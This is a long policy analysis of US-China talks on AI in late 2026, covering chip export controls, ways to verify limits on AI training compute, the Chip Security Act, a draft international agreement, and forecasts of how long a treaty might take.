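US trade representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI talks (Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). The controls did not come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

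Meanwhile, the United States tightened the controls. The Commerce Department announced its rule on foreign data centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Xi was milder, saying the two sides should constructively manage the disagreements they could not resolve at once.

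Keeping chips out of the AI talks has probably made them faster. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output (distillation). China rejected the charge, but its officials still came to New York 12 days later. Negotiators similarly reached the 1963 test ban quickly because they had left underground tests out of it. But talks that exclude chips also exclude the main means of limiting what either country can build.

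In unofficial talks in October 2025, experts from the United States and China discussed semiconductors and AI together and drew up recommendations for both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). The governments themselves have not discussed the two subjects together.

### Would chips buy limits on AI?

Supporters of linkage would offer China concessions on chips, such as access to better ones or a halt to new controls, in return for limits on AI. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), one of Beijing's aims is to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop the spiral of additional controls.

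The United States and China have also traded concessions on export controls. Under the truce of late 2025, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In return, China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Neither country accepted any limit on AI as part of the exchange.

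Trading chips for limits on AI is awkward because each chip delivered adds to the compute that the agreement is supposed to restrain. A trade would make more sense if the chips went to data centres that outsiders could inspect, or if Washington offered to stop adding export controls without selling more advanced chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) opposes relying on chips. The British think tank argues that Chinese buyers get around controls through smugglers and resellers in third countries. It also argues that hardware matters less as developers get more out of the same chips, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. It thinks countries will gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from having the best model. It recommends that allies agree on a combination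 of controls, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses powerful AI systems through the cloud.

Some later events support this. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. Trump has also suggested that the United States could sell China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the newest, so Beijing has little reason to make concessions for chips it expects to get anyway.

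But the article concedes that controls do limit the compute available to Chinese companies, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. The November rule also aims to close one of the larger gaps, rented access to compute abroad. If the controls are losing value, the United States has a reason to trade them away soon, but Beijing can see this too and wait until Washington will accept less in return. In Fearon's model, a government that expects its position to improve behaves this way.

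The administration rejects the trade for a different reason. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On that view, the controls protect the lead that makes Beijing willing to talk, so giving them up would end the talks. The claim is hard to test because China has other reasons to talk, including fear of AI accidents and military misunderstandings.

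### What Beijing wants and what it can withhold

China says it will keep talking to Washington about AI, but on 28 September its foreign ministry called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing it (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). In line with this, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views are not official policy, said in May that cooperation should be reciprocal, limited to high-risk problems and open to developing countries, and that China would not accept frameworks that the United States defines alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects such as testing methods and incident reports, which is roughly what the two governments have chosen.

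Beijing has also objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. That would be a problem for any cap on compute. If both countries froze their compute at present levels, China would be agreeing to stay behind, even though the terms would look equal. SALT I handled a similar imbalance with unequal limits on launchers. A compute agreement might likewise need a higher allowance for the country that is behind, which the US Congress would find hard to accept.

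China has been building up its own controls, and on 16 October it proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

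The draft would probably give Chinese officials only a little to concede in a future bargain, because American companies can already download many of the best Chinese models and the exemption for published work would keep those available. The draft also does not cover the remote use that Washington has just begun to restrict, so the two governments' controls do not yet apply to the same things.

Rare earths give China more leverage, because American manufacturers depend on them now. China has suspended, but not repealed, its controls on them until 10 January 2027, when the current trade truce ends. As of mid-November, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also suspended, but only until the end of that month. From 29 December Chinese exporters will need permission to sell certain robots, and *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' report,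 says that limits on selected AI products are to follow.

Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), attributes the truce to each side recognizing how much the other can still hurt it. China's leverage over minerals has probably restrained American chip policy, though it did not prevent the November rule. US media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and he said before the Shenzhen trip that he saw no point in insulting China just before arriving. Beijing has so far used minerals to fend off controls on China, and there is no sign that it has offered them in return for American limits on compute.

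### What would bring compute into the talks

For an agreement on mutual limits, Washington would first have to want limits on its own companies. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. As long as that is the policy, Washington will not back such an agreement, whatever Beijing offers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

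The American negotiators would also have to include the officials who control chip sales. Bessent leads the AI dialogue, but he said in May that decisions on H200 sales belonged to the Commerce Department, and in November he complained about its delays in restricting chips. Bessent and He Lifeng also handle the trade truce, so they could in principle put AI, chips and minerals in one package. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could stop the AI talks too, and the truce has only weeks left. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with trade, AI regulation and Taiwan reportedly on the agenda.

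Congress may soon limit the president's power to offer China chips, through bills that lawmakers plan to add to this month's defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law at the end of December, Trump could not offer those chips until at least the middle of 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. He could still offer looser licensing for older chips, but Chinese companies have shown little interest in those.

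The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told VOA that Beijing would face more uncertainty but would probably not change its approach, because the White House still makes most of the decisions. Qiu Wenxing, a minister at China's embassy in Washington, said on 3 December that Chinese diplomats would visit newly elected members of both parties, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. He hoped that 2027 would be a year for carrying out what the leaders had agreed.

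The change of US president in January 2029 is a harder constraint to avoid. If talks on compute opened in January 2027 and took 30 months, as SALT I did, they would finish in mid-2029, under a new president. Talks as short as New START's, which took 12 months, would finish in time, but New START's negotiators had an earlier treaty to copy from. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. The dialogue that began in Geneva did not outlast the last change of president, and the two countries took 28 months to hold another formal session.

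## How long would it take to make an agreement verifiable?

If Washington and Beijing brought compute into their talks, each would want a way to catch the other cheating. Inspectors could begin some checks within days of an agreement, using sales records, satellite images and visits to large data centres. Checking what chips compute without keeping inspectors on site would require hardware that engineers have not yet built. Published estimates imply that developing it would take at least three years.

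### What members would need to check

Members of a supplier agreement need to know where chips go after the sale and who uses them. A Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Malaysia, so a chip's location does not reveal its user. American lawmakers have addressed the two problems in separate bills. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the House passed a bill on remote use in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, so the Commerce Department acted through its November rule. The Chip Security Act, which addresses location, is still before Congress.

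Members of a mutual-limits agreement would also need to know how much compute each training run used, not just where the chips were. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. By the paper's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, so even a data centre that every government knew about could quickly break the cap.

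The table lists the main methods, starting with the readiest. Lead times for registers, large sites and on-chip records come from Scher and colleagues.

| Method | What it shows | In service in late 2026 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Who first bought the chips | Yes | None, though collecting them takes time |
| Chip register | Who holds each cluster, and where | Proposed only | 120 days after entry into force |
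| Satellites and inspections | Whether a site holds many chips | In part | Days or weeks for large sites |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | On over 100,000 Nvidia chips | One year under the Chip Security Act |
| On-chip records of use | What a chip has been computing | No | 2–5 years to develop, then 1–4 to install |

### Sales records and registers

Chip companies already know who bought their products, and Epoch AI traced most of the world's advanced AI chips to their owners without any legal powers. Under the draft agreement, governments would get several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell. Domestic authorities would see all of these records, but foreign inspectors might check only samples. Scher and colleagues think even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels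 at some point.

Sales records are weakest when a buyer resells. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Customs data would show the legal import and perhaps nothing after it. Outsiders know so little about the trade that Scher and colleagues' estimate of the number of H100s smuggled into China ranges from 100,000 to a million.

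A register would help by recording every later movement of chips. In the draft agreement, each government would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in its larger clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction, because a repair shop could otherwise put them back into use.

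The 120 days are the paper's estimate, and no government has tested it. The estimate also assumes that governments will be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before any cooling. Large data centres also need substations, and they give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites with the computing capacity of around 10,000 H100s. Some factories use as much power, so inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has become a data centre, though they could tell immediately once inside.

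The authors are unsure whether governments could find clusters as small as 1,000 chips this way, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors would then rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and police operations against smugglers. Police can do all of this in their own country, but a foreign government could not run a sting operation there without causing a diplomatic incident.

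NVIDIA says it will continue checking customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are where they should be. A mutual-limits agreement would instead need inspectors who answer to a rival government, a requirement that held up the test-ban talks for years.

### Location checks

A location check measures how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with a coded proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer that returns within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its identity code. According to Transformer, researchers had demonstrated the method on H100s for security purposes by September 2025.

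Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does part of this job. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data from the chips to a service Nvidia runs. Chips from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also provide cryptographic proof of their identity. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, works with the program but doesn't provide that proof.

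On 30 November Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It gave no start date. The tool covers over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the research centre CSET that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

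That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, which is most of what a supplier agreement needs. It would not distinguish Singapore from the nearby Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, or one data centre from the next, and inspectors checking a cap on training would need to know which building the chips are in.

Location checks are also easy to avoid on chips already in use. Current chips need an update before anyone can track them, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline it. They doubt that the security of today's chips would withstand a determined government. The checks are more useful against smugglers, because auditors can start by investigating chips that stop responding.

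Companies' reluctance seems to have delayed location checks more than engineering did. Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. About 14 months after Transformer described the H100 demonstration, Nvidia made its tool compulsory for some customers. It did so during a smuggling scandal and just before its chief executive faced Congress.

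### Records of what chips compute

Inspectors could check training runs on today's chips if they were allowed to stay in the building. Operators would declare what their chips had run, and inspectors would rerun a sample and compare the results. Meters on the power supply, cooling and network would give independent evidence. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires far more traffic between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could also install slow network cables to make large training runs impractical.

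Constant foreign access is a lot to ask. The alternative is to build the checks into the chip, which would record its own activity or refuse forbidden work, and would resist tampering. A 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that good solutions would take two to five years to develop and that less secure ones could be ready in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress a year later, so they used the report's full two to five years.

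Governments would then have to install the mechanisms in data centres. The 2024 report suggests this would take about four years if they wait for new chips to replace old ones. Scher and colleagues think technicians could modify existing chips in one or two years, provided somebody is already tracking them. Development and installation together would take three to seven years with modified chips, or six to nine with new ones. Counting from November 2025, the mechanisms would be in place by late 2028 at the earliest.

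Even these estimates assume a government that might cheat secretly but would face serious consequences if caught. A government willing to break the agreement openly could ignore the mechanism.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to detect the training of a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards a more powerful system. They wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. But a cap on training offers less protection as models get better at research, so every year of delay adds to what inspectors have to check.

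### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make the Commerce Department require tracking for AI chips sent abroad, is the closest thing to a legal mandate for verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a House version. The original Senate bill gave the department 180 days to require location verification. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft, extended this to one year.

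The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The vote came days after prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate's defence bill included the Act, though the administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). On 3 December the Act cleared its last obstacle to entering the final defence package, which both chambers still have to pass.

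Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* is probably the most detailed public version. The table shows its deadlines, assuming the president signs the law at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Time after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
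| Final rule, and tracking required for exports | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms compulsory, if the department wants them | Up to 2 years after the review | End of 2030 |

The one-year deadline is realistic partly because Huizenga's text defines security mechanisms broadly. Location checks by signal would qualify, as would periodic audits at the customer's site or regular statements from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. The department can't use the Act to require a kill switch or changes to hardware. It could waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security.

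The most useful provision for an international agreement, though it gets less attention, would let the department record the location and current user of each exported chip and make companies supply the information. That record would be the start of a chip register. Other governments would have reasons to cooperate, because the department's report must consider looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. The rule also has to deal with countries whose privacy or data laws forbid sending such information abroad.

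But the Act exempts chips inside the United States. The exemption makes sense for catching smugglers and would suit a supplier agreement. An agreement with China would need the same information about American data centres, and the Act would not require anyone to collect it. The Act would also leave out Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's.

### A draft agreement with China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues fills those gaps and is much stricter than anything governments have discussed. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. The two would form its executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. Taiwan, whose status Beijing disputes, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

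Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. That limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so each government could stop a medium-sized project in the other's country. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so inspectors would presumably receive many requests.

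Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. By the measure used in American export rules, this threshold is about 47 times lower than the one in the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. Chip factories would also be monitored, and production would stop at any plant where inspectors could not track the output.

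Governments would register the largest clusters first, because they are both the easiest to find and the quickest to break the cap.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This schedule is somewhat at odds with the draft's Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold. The authors seem to expect that owners will report on time and that finding those who don't will take two years. A few facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, so the schedule would at least let inspectors cover the bulk of them early, even if the last small clusters took much longer.

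The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the monitoring threshold would have to fall just as fast, from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for single machines. The draft presents restricting research as undesirable but as the only way to keep the chip limits meaningful, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

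They do not expect governments to sign soon, and they offer a possible six-stage path without dates. The first stage is a joint declaration and early tracking of chips, and the second adds yearly confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs. In the third stage the two countries would negotiate the limits while testing the checks, and the agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe and then building it. The planned incident channel and the statements on human control belong to the first two stages. No public account of the 2026 summits mentions an exchange of data-centre locations.

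### Auditing developers

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a less drastic treaty in 2025. Developers could continue above a compute threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine their models, protection against theft and internal management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban all runs above its cap.

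The audit treaty could probably start sooner. Scholefield and colleagues listed Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having AI safety institutes or similar bodies at the time. China was not on the list, so it would have to nominate a body that the others trusted.

The treaty depends on testing, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the result, and testers can't foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Governments would therefore be letting inspectors stop a company's most valuable project on evidence that experts might dispute. Counting operations is a cruder method, but its results are harder to dispute.

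Auditors can also examine only developers they know about. To find a hidden project, members would still need to know where the chips are, which would require some of the same registers and inspections.

### Why chips already sold are a problem

Every untracked sale adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find by slower methods. About 4.5 million of the chips in Epoch AI's count have no identified owner. Even if the Chip Security Act passes this month, tracking will not become mandatory for exports until around the end of 2027. The requirement would not cover chips already installed abroad unless someone exported or transferred them again, though the Commerce Department could try to check on them.

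Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. Based on the figures in their table, a government that gathered 10,000 smuggled H100s in one hidden site could exceed the draft's limit in little more than a day, however well inspectors monitored newer chips elsewhere.

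AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a register of new chips started now would eventually cover most of those in service. Governments could start one at home without any agreement. If they wait for a treaty, several more years of sales will have gone unrecorded, and better algorithms will have made each old chip more useful to anyone violating the treaty.

### Does verification have to come first?

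The case for waiting rests partly on Fearon's point that governments rarely bargain seriously when they cannot detect cheating. The United States and China also have little trust in each other. Scher and colleagues expect that if governments relied on voluntary declarations, each would assume the other was hiding chips. They also concede that a staged start would give states more time to set up secret data centres. A weak first agreement can also last, as the partial test ban did.

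Negotiators have reason to start early because waiting makes the checks harder. If they waited for secure on-chip records, they would sign in late 2028 at the earliest, with more chips to find and more capable models to watch. Earlier rivals signed the partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they had settled how to check everything.

The time needed depends on what the members promise. A supplier agreement can start with sales records and audits, because a leak reduces the benefit to members but does not leave any of them defenceless against a rival. An agreement with China could also start by registering data centres with more than 10,000 chips, since each side can check the other's list against its own satellite images.

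A registered data centre could break a cap on training within hours, so inspectors would need to be inside the largest data centres from the day the cap took effect. Negotiators would not have to wait for new chips, because inspectors could start with meters and declared workloads. The lead time would depend mostly on how soon both governments let inspectors in. On-chip records could later replace some of the inspectors.

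If the parties start with partial measures, they would be wise to write the next steps and their dates into the first text. The Chip Security Act sets such dates for Commerce officials, who must review stronger mechanisms at two years whether or not the issue still seems urgent.

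## How long do forecasters expect an agreement with China to take, and would it come in time?

Few people have forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to AI training. In the most detailed public forecast, from 2023, Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated about four years from the point at which fear of AI makes drastic measures politically possible. If that point came in January 2027, the two governments would sign around the start of 2031. That would be too late for forecasters who expect AI systems to be running AI research without human help by the end of 2028. Others don't expect the most capable systems until around the middle of the century.

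### What Guest was forecasting

Guest called his agreement Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards, or CHARTS. Its members would forbid training runs that had a high chance of producing a powerful AI system with goals its makers did not intend. Officials would identify those runs by rough indicators such as size. Inspectors and records kept by the chips would show whether members were complying, and members might also stop selling chips to non-members. Like the later draft by Scher and colleagues, CHARTS is a mutual-limits agreement, although Guest did not propose a compute threshold.

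He thought the route most likely to work was for the United States and its closest allies to agree informally on what they wanted, then bargain with China as a bloc. He reasoned that Beijing would not want an agreement that left out countries such as Britain, which could plausibly build advanced AI themselves. He gave this route about a 50 percent chance of being the easiest, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing 30 percent. Direct talks, he thought, would be simpler if the allies proved hard to coordinate.

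Guest started his count before the opening of talks, at what he called a risk awareness moment. After this point, concern about extreme AI risk is so high that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. By extreme measures he meant ones that politicians would previously have found unthinkable, or that impose very heavy costs. An accident, a speech or a slow change of opinion could bring about such a moment.

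He thought it 90 percent likely that CHARTS would need a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and 60 percent likely that it would also need one among the general public. One country might be enough because a worried government could offer the other something in return for joining.

### Five sets of past agreements

Guest began with five reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases whose average is the starting point of a forecast. He weighted them by how relevant he thought they were.

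| Reference class | What the time covers | Weight | Mean, years | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on a category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, NPT) | Formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the NPT to entry into force | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
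| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | 100% | | 4.54 |

The arithmetic is correct. Guest at first published the longest time in each class by mistake, but his corrected means give the 4.5 years he reported. The second row also matches the treaty dates. SALT I took 30 months, the INF Treaty 72 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 35, an average of 3.8 years.

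The classes contain fewer independent cases than they appear to in the table, because SALT I is in the first two rows and the last row is a subset of the one above it. Guest took the last two rows from Simonelli's dataset, so half of the weight comes from one source. All five classes also leave out talks that failed. Guest dealt with that separately by estimating the chance that serious talks would begin at all.

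### The class that took 9.4 years

Nuclear safeguards agreements get a fifth of the weight but contribute two-fifths of the result. Every country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must make an agreement with the IAEA that lets its inspectors verify the country's promise not to acquire them. Guest measured how long richer countries took to make these agreements, and left out poorer ones because they were less able to build a bomb.

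He used different start and end points for this class than for the others. He counted from when a country joined the treaty, which may have been long before it began negotiating with the IAEA, to when the agreement entered into force. For the other classes, he stopped counting at signature. A country with no plans for a bomb might also have seen no reason to hurry. The 9.4 years therefore probably include a lot of waiting and paperwork.

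Without this class, the remaining weights add up to 80 percent, and the average becomes 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years. The choice of weights matters much less than whether this class is included. Weighting all five classes equally gives 4.6 years, almost the same as Guest's figure, and any weighting of the other four gives between 2.9 and 3.9 years.

The safeguards agreements are better evidence about how long it takes to get working controls than about how long it takes to reach a deal, because these countries had already accepted the political bargain by joining the treaty. There is still a case for keeping them, since they are the only class made up entirely of arrangements for inspecting civilian facilities, and a cap on compute would need something similar for data centres.

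### From 4.5 years to four

Guest then adjusted the average for ways AI might differ. His largest adjustment was for motivation, since governments that feared a catastrophe would negotiate faster than usual. He made a medium one for technology, suggesting that language models could help find compromises, and a small one for work that researchers could do in advance. He weighed these against the difficulty of verifying AI, the falling number of new agreements since the Cold War, and the months that might pass between the risk awareness moment and the first session. He also noted that frightened governments might stall while they learned which measures worked best.

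The result was four years, with a range of two to eight. Cutting the 3.3-year average by the same proportion would give about 2.9 years.

Guest expected little delay after signature. He gave a 70 percent chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or members would mostly be following it informally, and said that two months of further work might move that estimate to anywhere between 40 and 80 percent. Three of the six arms-control treaties in the earlier comparison (the partial test ban, SALT I and the INF Treaty) entered into force within six months. The other three took between about ten months and more than four years. Guest assumed that negotiators would settle the details of verification during the talks. If they wanted secure records from inside the chips, they would also have to wait for engineers.

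### The chance that serious talks begin

The four-year forecast applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously, meaning in good faith and with enough motivation that they would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. Guest put the chance of such negotiations at about 40 percent. He multiplied a 60 percent chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what to ask for by a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would follow.

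Even the 40 percent figure generously assumes risk awareness moments among both the public and policy elites in both countries, and at least ten experienced people working full time to promote the agreement. Guest looked for data on how often governments conclude proposed agreements and found none, so the two inputs are his own judgement.

He left open whether an agreement could arrive before AI became too dangerous for it to help. Later in 2023, an author at the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated at least a 40 percent chance that there would be enough time. The author's own initial guess was that negotiations would take one to two years, with governments agreeing on a principle first and the details later, but the author deferred to Guest's more extensive research and used four years. The author then added six to twelve months for oversight to start working, or one to three months with good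 preparation.

The Bristol estimate depends mostly on its assumption about AI progress. It was based on a review of forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20 percent a year. The review's median was 2045, with a one-in-ten chance by 2025. The author doubted the short timelines and set aside the longest ones. Someone who expects transformative AI before 2030 would get a much lower figure from the same method. The estimate's 40 percent is only the chance that there is enough time. Multiplying it by Guest's 40 percent chance of serious talks gives about 16 percent, before allowing for the chance that no risk awareness moment comes.

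### Newer forecasts

Since then, forecasters have mostly estimated the chance that the two countries will reach an agreement by a given year. In November 2025, users of Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, gave a 17 percent chance that both countries would have joined a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, 26 percent by 2035 and 36 percent by 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). As of June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9 percent chance of a narrower agreement between the two to limit frontier AI development before 2029.

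These can be compared with Guest's figures if one treats his range as a probability distribution. He described ranges of this kind as showing how far more research might change his mind, but he also pictured this one as roughly lognormal, a shape with a long tail of slow outcomes. A lognormal distribution with a median of four years, and a 5 percent chance of falling below two or above eight, gives

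chance of signing within t years = Φ(ln(t ÷ 4) ÷ 0.42)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 5 percent within two years, 25 percent within three and 50 percent within four.

If risk awareness moments had occurred in both countries by January 2027, Guest's figures, multiplied by the 40 percent chance of serious talks, would imply about a 2 percent chance of an agreement before 2029, 10 percent by 2030 and 38 percent by 2035. Metaculus users give higher odds for the next few years and lower odds for 2035. Their near-term odds may be higher because a weak treaty that merely monitored AI would satisfy their longer-running question. Their 2035 odds may be lower because they also had to allow for the chance that no risk awareness moment comes.

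Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan in July 2026 for a verified deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with him, report that the team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The team wants the deal and has spent a year working out how it could succeed.

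Foreign-policy experts are not much more optimistic. Brandt and Segal surveyed more than 350 of them between April and June 2026 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Over 80 percent expected little coherence in the world's AI rules by 2035. A plurality thought a binding agreement among many countries was most likely to come through an agreement between the United States and China, and more than 70 percent thought a serious accident would bring rules closer together. The Council on Foreign Relations recruited the respondents from its members and partner institutes, and 84 percent were based in North America, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in China.

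### Was 2026 a risk awareness moment?

The Bristol author gave a 60 percent chance that policy elites would have a risk awareness moment by 2026. The American public has become worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC the following month, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

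Polls like these don't measure what people would give up. About half of the respondents in the October poll also rated promoting innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, whereas CHARTS would stop some training runs.

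It is also unclear how much public opinion matters. The Bristol author excluded it, citing Gilens and Page's study of 1,779 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the middle class gets the policies it wants more often than that result implies.

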